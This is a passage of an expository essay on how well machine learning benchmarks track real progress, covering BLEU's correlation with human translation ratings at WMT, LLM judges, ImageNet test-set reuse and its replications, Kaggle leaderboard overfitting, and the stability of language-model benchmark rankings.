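BLEU also had loopholes that no system in these trials seems to have used. It checks whether word sequences occur in the reference, but not where. Cutting a translation wherever two neighbouring words don't match the reference as a pair, then shuffling the pieces, therefore doesn't lower its score. A translation of k words with b matching pairs can be rearranged this way in at least (k − b)! ways. An 18-word example with ten matching pairs has at least 8!, or 40,320, versions, and nearly all of them are gibberish. For some translations in the 2005 evaluation, the number exceeded 10⁷³. Better systems produce translations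 closer to the references, with fewer mismatched pairs, so their output can be rearranged in fewer ways.

Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to a single system, comparing similar systems, and tuning a system's settings until a better metric came along. They advised against using it to compare radically different approaches. They also suggested revisiting older work that had failed to raise BLEU, including attempts to add grammatical structure to statistical systems. When researchers drop good ideas because they don't raise a metric, the harm is hard to see because the ideas disappear from the literature.

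### Ten years of correlations

An annual contest let researchers keep checking BLEU against human judgements. It is now the Conference on Machine Translation but is still known by its old initials, WMT. *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) dates it to 2005 and reports 10 to 15 participating groups a year. The organisers supplied a free baseline system to make entry easy and had people judge the entries. From 2007 they also ran a contest for metrics alongside it, ranking each metric by its correlation with the human judgements.

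In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers must show that a convenient measurement such as viral load predicts what happens to patients. He searched the field's main archive by fixed rules and found 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation in 34 papers. Using a German medical institute's thresholds, he called a correlation high at 0.85 or above, medium from 0.70 to 0.85, and low from 0 to 0.70. Most correlations for whole translation systems were medium or high. Correlations were poor for single sentences and short texts, and for programs that generate text without translating.

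BLEU's correlation with human rankings varied widely even when the task hardly changed. Reiter lists the correlations for news translation at ten successive WMT events.

| Year | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
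| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Fourteen of the twenty values are below 0.70, and the correlation for English–German fell from 0.83 to 0.22 in one year. Anyone using BLEU in a new setting would have had trouble predicting how far to trust it.

For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human judgements rose over a decade in which the field treated BLEU as its target, although Goodhart's law would suggest a decline. The formula hardly changed over that period, but the mix of competing systems did. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) suggests that strong rule-based systems with low BLEU scores kept the early correlations down. By 2016 few such systems entered, and raters mostly preferred the statistical ones. The rise is imperfect evidence because in 2014 WMT switched from Spearman's correlation, which compares only rank orders, to Pearson's, which also accounts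 for the size of the gaps between scores. Still, the table shows no sign that BLEU became less reliable through use.

Reiter concluded that BLEU is good enough for its original purpose, helping developers weed out bad ideas, but should not be the main evidence for a scientific claim. He also worried that nearly all the studies compared BLEU with the judgements of paid or volunteer raters in artificial conditions, and that none measured a system's effect on real users. Human ratings are also a proxy for that effect, though a closer one than BLEU.

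### The best four systems

*Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) compared BLEU with human ratings of translations. Raters scored each translation on a scale of up to 100. The contest organisers standardised each rater's scores, to allow for strict and lenient raters, and averaged them for each system. Across all the systems in a language pair, BLEU's correlation with these averages ranged from 0.74 for English–Gujarati to 0.99 for English–Lithuanian.

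These high values are largely due to averaging. For German–English, a version of BLEU for single sentences agreed with raters about which translation was better in only about 53 percent of 85,365 pairs, even though the raters' scores for the two translations in each pair differed by more than 25 points. Over the full test set of 2,000 sentences, BLEU's correlation with the raters' ranking of the 16 German–English systems was 0.85.

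Ma and colleagues then ranked the systems by human score and recomputed the correlation for smaller and smaller groups of the top systems. In seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the group shrank, and for the best four systems it was near zero or negative. Many metrics with correlations around 0.9 across all systems seemed to be no help with the systems researchers most wanted to compare.

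Mathur and colleagues doubted the obvious explanation, that metrics fail on good translations, perhaps because good systems paraphrase more freely. If it were true, the correlation should have fallen most for the language pairs with the best translations. In four pairs, the top systems were close to human quality. Among these, the correlation fell for German–English and English–German, held steady for English–Russian, and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

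They also objected to the method, since a correlation among four systems is much less stable than one among 16. They kept the group size fixed and slid a window of four or eight systems from the bottom of the ranking to the top. With windows of four, the correlations varied widely. In German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation for the top four was −1. Such a reversal can happen when the three systems shared by both groups are nearly tied, because the fourth then determines the sign. With windows of eight, the correlations were steadier and showed no consistent trend with system quality.

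This evidence suggests that the drop in correlation occurs in any small set of similar systems, good or bad. Restricting the range of quality lowers the correlation even if the metric's errors stay the same. Mathur and colleagues add that 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few to settle whether metrics do get worse for the best systems, so their analysis removes the main evidence for that claim without refuting it.

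### Outliers

A few very bad systems can have the opposite effect and make a metric look excellent. Almost any metric gives a terrible system a low score, and one point far from the rest can dominate Pearson's correlation. Mathur and colleagues looked for such systems using human scores alone, so that they wouldn't delete cases merely because the metric had got them wrong. For a human score s they computed

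z = (s − median) / MAD, where MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median|)

and removed a system if z was above 2.5 or below −2.5. The median makes the test robust, since one extreme system can shift an ordinary average and so hide itself. The table gives some of their results for BLEU and for YiSi-1, a newer metric that compares the meanings of phrases using a neural language model.

| Language pair | Systems | BLEU, all | BLEU, outliers removed | YiSi-1, all | YiSi-1, outliers removed |
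|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Chinese–English | 15 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

For English–German, removing two of the 22 systems lowers BLEU's correlation with human judgements from 0.97 to 0.81 and reveals a gap between BLEU and the newer metric. If BLEU's errors are independent of quality, two systems bad enough to make the spread of quality 2.9 times as wide would account for the whole drop. For Gujarati–English, removing the outlier raised the correlation of most metrics, because they had scored it too high. Removing the human-edited entry of 2005 also raised BLEU's correlation.

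The extreme case was YiSi-2, a relative of YiSi-1 that compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference. Its correlation with human judgements for English–German was 0.92 across all the systems and −0.01 without the two outliers, so it could be used to identify a bad system but not to rank the others.

The figures also depended on the BLEU software. The 0.97 and 0.81 come from one widely used implementation. Another, which splits text into words differently, gave 0.92 and 0.42 on the same translations.

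### What a BLEU gain is worth

Researchers mostly need to know whether a new system is better than the old one, not how closely BLEU correlates with human ratings. So Mathur and colleagues took all 1,362 pairs of systems that had competed in the same language pair in 2019 and compared the difference in BLEU with the difference in human ratings, testing each for significance. Researchers usually multiply BLEU by 100 and report it in points, so 0.30 is 30 points.

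| BLEU difference | What the raters found |
|---|---|
| not statistically significant | a significant difference in about half of the pairs |
| significant, under 3 points | no significant difference in more than half |
| 3 to 5 points | no significant difference in about a quarter |

Most published papers reported BLEU gains of 1 or 2 points, and people could detect an improvement in about half of the cases where the gain was that size. The top row shows that BLEU also missed real improvements, so a researcher who discarded every change without a significant BLEU gain would have lost some of them. A threshold high enough to exclude false gains would exclude most research, while one low enough to keep good ideas would accept nearly every change. Mathur and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at neural systems from researchers, so a mixture of system types did not cause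 it.

Failure to detect a difference doesn't show that two systems are equal. WMT typically collected 1,500 to 2,500 ratings for each system, which could be too few to detect a small true gain, so some of the BLEU gains that raters missed may have been real but tiny. Most of these false gains were ties in the human ratings, which matters for the accumulation of small steps because adopting a change with no effect wastes time but doesn't make systems worse, as adopting a harmful one does.

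Checking several metrics is of limited help, because they often make the same errors. Mathur and colleagues compared five metrics and found that all the others shared more than half of any one metric's errors. BLEU and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, shared 80 percent of their errors. Some of this overlap must come from chance in the human ratings, since an unlucky set of ratings makes every metric look wrong. The rest is shared bias, and comparing the metrics with each other can't reveal it.

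In 2021, Benjamin Marie, Atsushi Fujita and Raphael Rubino reviewed 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020. About three quarters used BLEU and no other metric, although researchers had proposed more than a hundred alternatives in the same years.

### Why translation improved anyway

The most important changes in machine translation produced large BLEU gains. Phrase-based systems assembled translations from memorised fragments. From about 2015, neural systems replaced them, using a single network that processes the whole sentence before producing a translation. The Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, relates every word directly to every other. On the English–German test set from 2014, a leading phrase-based system scored about 20.7 BLEU points, Google's neural system of 2016 scored 24.6, and the Transformer scored 28.4. These figures come from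 different papers and are not perfectly comparable, but each step was about four points, several times the usual published gain.

Mathur and colleagues found that raters fail to confirm about one in four differences of that size, so settling whether the newer system was better took human ratings as well as scores. When Google compared its neural system with its own phrase-based one in 2016, raters found on average 60 percent fewer errors in the neural system's translations of simple, isolated sentences. The WMT evaluations show a longer trend. In 2006 a phrase-based system could beat a rule-based one on BLEU and still produce translations that read worse. Ten years later human judges mostly preferred the statistical systems, and by 2019 they rated the best neural systems close to human translators in four language pairs.

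WMT's human evaluation mattered because research groups could not raise their results in it by matching the reference's wording. If BLEU had drifted far from quality, the organisers would have found systems with high BLEU scores near the bottom of the human ranking and published the result, as they did with the fading correlations of 2019. The contribution of this check is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the history without it. The check was also not fully independent of BLEU. In 2019, raters for most translations into English saw the same reference that BLEU used, so they may have favoured similar wording. Raters for translations out of English worked from the source.

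Everyday use is a cruder check on whether translations improved. Way (2018), in *Quality expectations of machine translation*, estimates that Google translated about 75 billion words a day in 2012 and cites the company's figure of 143 billion for 2016. He argues that people would stop using the systems if they were dissatisfied. More people had smartphones by 2016, and the service was free, so the growth in use overstates the gain in quality. Still, that growth makes it hard to believe that translations had not improved over a decade of rising scores.

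Way also mentions that neural systems sometimes produce fluent sentences that are not translations of the source at all. Careless readers miss this error, and raters who judge only fluency would reward it. Older systems rarely produced a well-formed sentence unrelated to the original, so a change of technology can alter which errors human evaluators need to look for.

### Learned metrics and language-model judges

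The main replacements for BLEU are learned metrics, neural networks that compare meanings instead of matching words. Many are trained on past human ratings. In 2021 Tom Kocmi and colleagues at Microsoft tested metrics on 4,380 systems with 2.3 million human judgements, far more data than any WMT event had supplied. COMET, a learned metric, identified the better of two systems about five times out of six, and BLEU about three times out of four. Kocmi and colleagues concluded that relying on BLEU alone had led developers to make bad decisions about which systems to release. The WMT organisers subtitled their 2022 metrics report "Stop using BLEU – neural metrics are better and more robust".

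Large language models (LLMs) have since become both the strongest translators and common judges of translation, prompted to find errors or give a grade. The organisers of WMT25, the 2025 translation contest, used LLM judges and several learned metrics to produce a first ranking in 30 language pairs. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gives reasons to distrust that ranking. The learned metrics correlate strongly with one another, so combining them adds less information than combining independent metrics would. Developers may already have used LLM judges to optimize the systems under test. The organisers also applied the metrics to whole paragraphs, although earlier researchers had mostly established their reliability on sentences. They announced that human results would replace the automatic ranking.

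Even with better metrics, small differences between translation systems remain hard to measure, because the systems have improved too. The general WMT25 report has the subtitle "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets". Strong systems all do well on an easy test, so the gaps between them shrink relative to the error of any judge. The subtitle of the report on the 2025 metrics contest includes "references still help", so the human translations that BLEU depends on are still useful. The next year's subtitle was "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", which is good news for researchers who cannot afford to use the largest models as judges.

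*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that scores translations in several passes without a reference translation. Across 21 language pairs, it ranked strong general-purpose models near the top and small open models near the bottom. Its final pass, a consistency check, changed 10.1 percent of 26,885 scores but had little effect on the ranking of systems. Like BLEU at its best, the judge can evidently rank systems roughly without scoring every translation correctly.

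The human translations in the same ranking are harder to interpret. FACET seems to have scored machine translations corrected by people above translations that people wrote from scratch. Perhaps the corrected versions were more polished. Or an LLM judge with no reference may favour translations that stay close to the structure of the source and penalize a human translator's freer choices. Such a preference would be a bias between kinds of translation, like BLEU's in 2005, when it underrated the entry that people had edited.

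Developers already use judges of this sort to choose translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a pool of candidate translations for each passage. LLM judges compared the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most votes was submitted. On the 2025 test data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately and keeping the highest-scoring one. If LLM judges do prefer literal translations, the method would also make submissions more literal, and a similar judge would then rate them too highly. Only people who read both languages can tell whether that has happened. The WMT26 organisers still employed human raters for the general translation task, with a design they call "contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

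## ImageNet and the reuse of one test set

Translation researchers could check BLEU against human raters every year. Image classification had no such routine check, and its researchers measured progress mostly on one set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The organisers of the annual contest kept the labels of their official test set secret, but they published the labels of these "validation" images so that researchers could try things out. Most papers then both developed and tested their models on the validation images, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

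The search for better classifiers worked as a selection process, though nobody directed it. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest by a wide margin, and other groups began copying and varying it. VGG used more layers with smaller filters. ResNet added shortcuts that let a signal skip layers, which made it possible to train a network of 152 layers. DenseNet added even more connections between layers. Researchers built on the variants that raised the score and abandoned most of the others. Over a decade they scored thousands of models on the same images.

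Each new model builds on earlier winners, so repeated selection on one test set differs from picking the best of a hundred independent candidates. If a design won partly because it happened to suit these particular photographs, models based on it could keep that chance advantage and add their own.

### How far a reused test set could mislead

A model's true accuracy is its accuracy over the whole population of images from which the test images are a sample. A test set of 50,000 images gives a good estimate for one model that nobody adjusted to it. At 76 percent accuracy, the score differs from the true accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points only about one time in twenty.

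With many models, one of them is likely to get lucky. If someone fixes k models before seeing any scores, then with probability 1 − δ every score is within

√(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

of the true accuracy, where n is the number of test images. For a million models, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 1.3 points. The bound grows so slowly that the number of models hardly matters.

Researchers don't fix their models in advance, though, but design each one after seeing the last score. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that a simple adaptive strategy can inflate a score by as much as the order of √(k/n).

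| Models scored | Error bound if fixed in advance (points) | Worst case if designed adaptively, √(k/n) (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 | no useful limit |

In the worst case, reusing a test set lets someone score above chance without any skill at classification. Suppose a test has 50,000 images and two equally common labels, and someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Each set scores close to 50 percent. They then keep the sets that scored above half, reverse every answer in the others, and let all 1,000 vote on each image. The combined guesses are still no better than chance on new images, but they score about 54.5 percent on this test. After 50,000 submissions, they would score about 79 percent. Each set has only a tiny advantage, but the vote adds these advantages up because they are all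 on the same images.

Researchers do something similar when they combine several high-scoring models into one. By 2019, after years of such work on ImageNet, a sceptic could reasonably have suspected that several points of the published progress applied only to those 50,000 photographs.

### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht and colleagues tested the suspicion by repeating the process that had produced the original test images, for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories that many more groups had the computing power to experiment on.

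For CIFAR-10, the team drew new pictures from the same larger collection its creators had used. Two graduate students on the project labelled them following the original instructions, which produced a test set of 2,000 images. For ImageNet, the team searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals. They showed online workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select those that contained an object of a given category. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The team mixed some original validation images into the grids to measure their selection frequencies too, then drew ten new pictures per category so that the two distributions matched. They removed incorrect images from the resulting 10,000 by hand.

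They then ran published classifiers on both versions of each test. Every model did worse on the new one.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (before deep learning) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 → 65 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 → 64 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 → 44 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 → 21 |
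| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 → 1 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 → 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 → 31 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 → 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 → 1 |

Accuracy on the new test images was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's drop in top-5 accuracy was about as large as the field's gain over five years. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. The swaps near the top were between models such as NASNet and PNASNet, which were 0.4 points apart on the old images and level on the new ones.

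To explain the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Write L for a model's error rate, S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the populations of images behind them. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The adaptivity gap, L(S) − L(D), is the amount by which a score overstates a model's accuracy because its designers had seen earlier scores on the same images. The distribution gap, L(D) − L(D′), arises if the new photographs are harder on average. The generalization gap, L(D′) − L(S′), comes only from chance in drawing the new sample, because nobody had tuned a model to the new images. With 10,000 images, chance moves a score by at most about one point either way, at 95 percent confidence, so the other two gaps together account for more than ten points.

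No single model can show how much each contributes. A series of models can, because the later ones come after more rounds of tuning on the old images. If tuning had inflated the scores, the later models should lose more on the new images. The opposite happened. Recht and colleagues found that straight lines fit the results well:

- on ImageNet, new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2
- on CIFAR-10, new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

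A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old test went with a gain of more than one point on the new one. They concluded that the new images were harder and that adaptivity was unlikely to have caused the drop.

Two further test sets, drawn from the same pool of Flickr photographs by different selection rules, supported the distribution explanation. When the team took the ten pictures per category that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower on pictures that at least 70 percent of workers had selected, and 11.8 points lower on the test set with matched selection frequencies. The selection rule alone moved average accuracy by 14 points, about the full range among the convolutional networks they tested that came after AlexNet's generation.

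The slopes need careful reading. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each classifier has a skill s, the difficulty of the images is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A test that is harder by a fixed amount then lowers every classifier's accuracy by the same distance on the scale of Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. That distance is fewer percentage points when accuracy is near 100 percent. The CIFAR-10 results fit this closely. PyramidNet loses 2.9 points and the random-features model loses 12.5, but each loses 0.45 on the Φ⁻¹ scale. The slope of 1.69 is therefore about what a uniformly harder test would produce, and it doesn't show that better models are more robust in any deeper sense.

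On ImageNet the loss on this scale is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for PNASNet. If PNASNet's loss had also been 0.31, it would have scored about 1.5 points higher on the new test. Adaptivity that grew over the years could explain the difference, but so could chance, since each new score is uncertain by about a point.

The experiment also can't detect an adaptivity gap that is the same size for every model, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. If reusing the test set had raised every model's score by three points, the ranking and the slope would look the same.

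### A bias in the replication

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues at MIT found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that much of the drop came from how the new ImageNet test set had been matched to the old one. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality check, whereas the Flickr pool was unfiltered. A Flickr picture that eight of ten workers selected was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same score to be a mediocre one that had scored well by chance. As a result, matching the scores filled the new test set with pictures that were harder to recognise than their scores indicated.

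They compare it to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads every time, the two groups look identical until you flip them again. This is regressional Goodhart, and it occurred within the experiment that tested for it, with selection frequency as the proxy and recognisability as the goal.

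Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again, with 40 workers looking at each picture. The average was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71 and 73 percent. Engstrom and colleagues also reran the matching on the original data with five workers per picture instead of ten, and the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

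After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained. The remainder could include both an adaptivity gap and real differences between the two sets of photographs, and the data can't separate them. Some of it may also be further bias, since the correction ignores that some workers are stricter than others. So if the new photographs were no easier than the old in other respects, any inflation that all models share is a few points at most.

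The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13 in their own fit to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. It is still true that gains on the old test came with gains of about the same size on the new one, but the claim that the new gains were larger no longer holds. Even at a slope of 0.92, the bottom of that range, the 26-point gain from AlexNet to PNASNet would shrink only to about 24 points.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

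Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, provides a cleaner test of adaptivity. Like Netflix in its film-rating contest, it uses one part of the hidden data for a running public ranking and the rest for a private ranking that decides the winner. Organisers usually split one dataset to make the two parts, so in most contests the two distributions should differ little, and a large difference between public and private scores suggests overfitting.

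In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings across more than a hundred Kaggle contests. They reported little evidence of substantial overfitting, which they call somewhat surprising because many contestants had repeatedly checked their progress against the public data.

Individual contests do show overfitting to a public leaderboard. Close to 2,000 people took part in one that involved finding signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team led by Luboš Motl that was first on the public ranking and eighth on the final one. By its own account, the team had "played" the public leaderboard, adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise the score. Its results peaked sharply at those settings on the public data but not on the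 private data. Eighth place was still an excellent result in a field that large, so overfitting changed the order within a tight group at the top but didn't lift a poor method into it.

Likewise, *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, grades them against the private leaderboard because submissions sometimes overfit the public one.

### Why reuse did so little harm

The worst case in the theory requires somebody to exploit the test set efficiently, and several things may have prevented that.

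Mania and colleagues measured how often pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers were both right or both wrong on the same image. If the models had made independent mistakes, the average pair would have agreed on 62 percent of images, but the average pair agreed on 85 percent. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8 percent of images and wrong on the same 4.7 percent.

When models get mostly the same images right and wrong, testing another one adds little chance of a misleading score. For typical ImageNet accuracy, the usual calculation guarantees with 95 percent confidence that 257,397 models fixed in advance will all score within one point of their true accuracy. Accounting for the models' similarity raises this number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent. Real models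 share mistakes on the hard images too, so Mania and colleagues think the true number is probably higher.

Similarity between models also makes comparisons more precise. If two models are each 75.6 percent accurate and agree on 85 percent of images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.17 points, compared with 0.27 if their mistakes were independent. Their accuracy could still differ by up to 15 points at that level of agreement, so agreement doesn't prevent progress.

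These guarantees mostly concern models fixed in advance. For adaptive design, the improvement requires that a fairly small set of representative models resemble everything a researcher might have tried, and nobody has established that for ImageNet's history. Mania and colleagues have partial evidence from CIFAR-10. They ran a program that searches for network designs by learning from earlier results, and sampled 20 of its designs at random. These averaged 96.8 percent accuracy and agreed on 97.5 percent of images, whereas independent mistakes would give about 94 percent agreement. Copying, which drives selection in the field, is a plausible cause of such similarity. If it is the cause, it also makes the test set safer to reuse.

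Researchers can adapt to a test set only through the information they get from its scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that limits this information. It publishes a new score only if that score clearly beats the best so far, and otherwise repeats that best score. Research communities may follow a similar rule without intending to, because people build on record-breaking models and ignore the rest.

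Counting the models a researcher might end up with shows how much this could help. If 1,000 submissions each return an exact score, there are so many possible sequences of scores, and hence possible models, that applying the bound for models fixed in advance to all of them at once allows an error of 33 points. If the researcher learns only which 20 submissions set a record, and each new record to the nearest tenth of a point, the same calculation allows about 4.4 points.

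In *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang instead count the bits needed to describe a new model to an imagined expert who fell asleep when the test set was created. Only those bits could contain anything learned from the test set. For 50,000 images, with 95 percent confidence, a 300-bit description limits the overstatement of accuracy to about 4.6 percentage points, and a 1,000-bit description limits it to about 8.3. These limits are much tighter than the adaptive worst case but larger than the overstatement the replications found.

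Blum and Hardt used their rule, the Ladder, to rescore 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings were very close to Kaggle's own. So the rule did little harm, but the contest seems not to have needed it either. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test sample is small. No rule limited feedback on ImageNet. Anyone could download the labels and see which images a model got wrong, so this explanation relies on researchers' habits.

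Vitaly Feldman, Roy Frostig and Hardt argued in 2019 that having many categories makes overfitting harder. With 1,000 categories, random guessing gets about 50 of the 50,000 images right, and a lucky set of guesses might get 57. Learning that a set was lucky reveals almost nothing about any one image's label. The voting trick that gained 4.5 points on a two-label test would gain about a twentieth of a point on ImageNet.

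Overfitting the test set is easier for someone who starts with a good classifier. For most images the right answer is among the classifier's two best guesses, and choosing between them is nearly a two-label problem. The number of categories also can't fully explain the lack of overfitting, because CIFAR-10 has only ten and shows no more sign of adaptive overfitting than ImageNet.

A commenter in jxmorris12's Hacker News thread about Hardt's book argues that machine learning has progressed despite the abuse of benchmarks because researchers use a published method only if it also works on their own data. If a method exploits one test set, other groups drop it when it fails elsewhere. This would remove such methods after they win on a benchmark, whereas the other explanations concern why few of them win in the first place.

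The idea is plausible and fits the way AlexNet's successors spread into other uses of computer vision. But it is hard to test, because the replication studies mostly include models that other researchers adopted, or that at least had available code. A direct test would retrain methods that scored well on ImageNet and then stopped appearing in the literature, and check whether they do worse on new data than the methods that lasted.

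These explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect the full account to combine several of them. Many of the studies come from an overlapping group of researchers, including Hardt, Recht, Ludwig Schmidt and John Miller. The work of Engstrom and colleagues is valuable partly because it came from another group and found a real error that did not overturn the main conclusion about adaptivity.

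### Rankings that transfer and scores that do not

Hardt generalizes from this record in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), arguing that accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models often does. In an essay, he calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. On this view, a score of 82.9 percent on ImageNet is a poor prediction of a classifier's accuracy on someone's holiday photographs, but that classifier will probably still beat one that scored 74.2 percent.

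Recht and colleagues had tried to copy ImageNet as closely as possible. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried to make a dataset of the same size that was as different from ImageNet as possible. They chose 1,000 nouns that ImageNet doesn't use and picked images for each from a huge web collection by comparing captions with the noun's dictionary definition. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. The two datasets look different enough that a network could tell which one an image came from 97 percent of the time.

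They then took nine network designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, and trained each from scratch on the new images. Retraining tests the design itself, separately from what a particular network learned from ImageNet. Because they expected a certain order, they could have been tempted to keep adjusting a model until it ranked where they expected. To guard against this, they set the same tuning budget for all nine in advance and allowed a wider search only if a model failed to train.

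The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 percent, against 57 to 85 on ImageNet, but the improvements were nearly proportional. Salaudeen and Hardt divided each model's accuracy by AlexNet's and found that the results on the two datasets fitted a line with slope 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. If the best design's advantage had come from quirks of 50,000 particular photographs, it should have shrunk on unrelated ones.

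The nine designs were landmarks, though, and most were several points apart. Salaudeen and Hardt also trained them on CIFAR-10, where some of the best models had overlapping error bars and the order held only on average. The experiment is strong evidence that ImageNet ranked models correctly when they were far apart, but we can learn little from it about the small differences that most papers report. Label errors also matter for those small differences. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that, among the best models, the original score tracks accuracy on corrected labels less closely.

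*Position* (2025), a critique of testing AI systems with exams designed for people, accepts that rankings are stable, but only when all the models learned from the same data. The ImageNet classifiers in these studies generally did, and Salaudeen and Hardt made it a requirement. The critique also claims that small random fluctuations easily change accuracy scores. Recht and colleagues' results contradict this, because they calculated that chance could explain only about one point of the drop on ImageNet. Differences in how people choose the images change the scores far more.

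### The same question for language models

Developers of large language models choose their own training data, so *Position*'s condition fails for most comparisons between these models. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports Hardt's own finding that rankings on benchmarks combining many language tasks are much less stable than rankings in the ImageNet era. Adding a few weak models to such a leaderboard can change the order of the strong ones.

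Tests from 2026 give mixed results. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that programs can compare, on an artificial benchmark of library-style subject classification and on two collections of real texts. The researchers then extended the comparison to retrieval, clustering and pair-matching. Before running those tests, they defined agreement as a rank correlation of at least 0.6 with an uncertainty range that excluded zero. All eight comparisons met this standard even without the three weakest models, which could have inflated the correlations as very bad translation systems inflated BLEU's. However, rankings with a correlation of 0.6 can still differ considerably, and the two real collections agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.958.

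*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that rankings on tests of common sense poorly predict which language models do best on practical tasks. A model's rank typically changed by six or seven places between a benchmark and a task, and the top three models on one were seldom the top three on the other. This is a harder test than *ImageNot*, because it changes the task as well as the data.

Some benchmarks can't rank models reliably. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and excluded eight for this reason. Four were too easy to separate the models. The other four gave results that didn't match those from HELM, a large public evaluation project, in a check for rankings that depend on whether a model writes its answer in the required format.

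Test questions can also favour particular families of models. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) estimated which questions gave each family an unexpected advantage, using two groups of models with no owners in common. On every benchmark tested, the patterns in the two groups matched more often than chance would produce, with median correlations from 0.31 to 0.59. Changing the mix of questions could therefore reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores. On WinoGrande, however, close pairs changed places no more often than expected, even though the patterns were repeatable.

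## Score gains that do not come from better quality

The replications showed that progress on ImageNet carried over to new photographs, but not what had raised the scores. The new test images came from the same kind of web search and labelling as the old ones, so a network that had learned patterns specific to that process would have done well on both. A fresh test set of the same kind therefore can't detect causal Goodhart, in which the score rises but quality doesn't.

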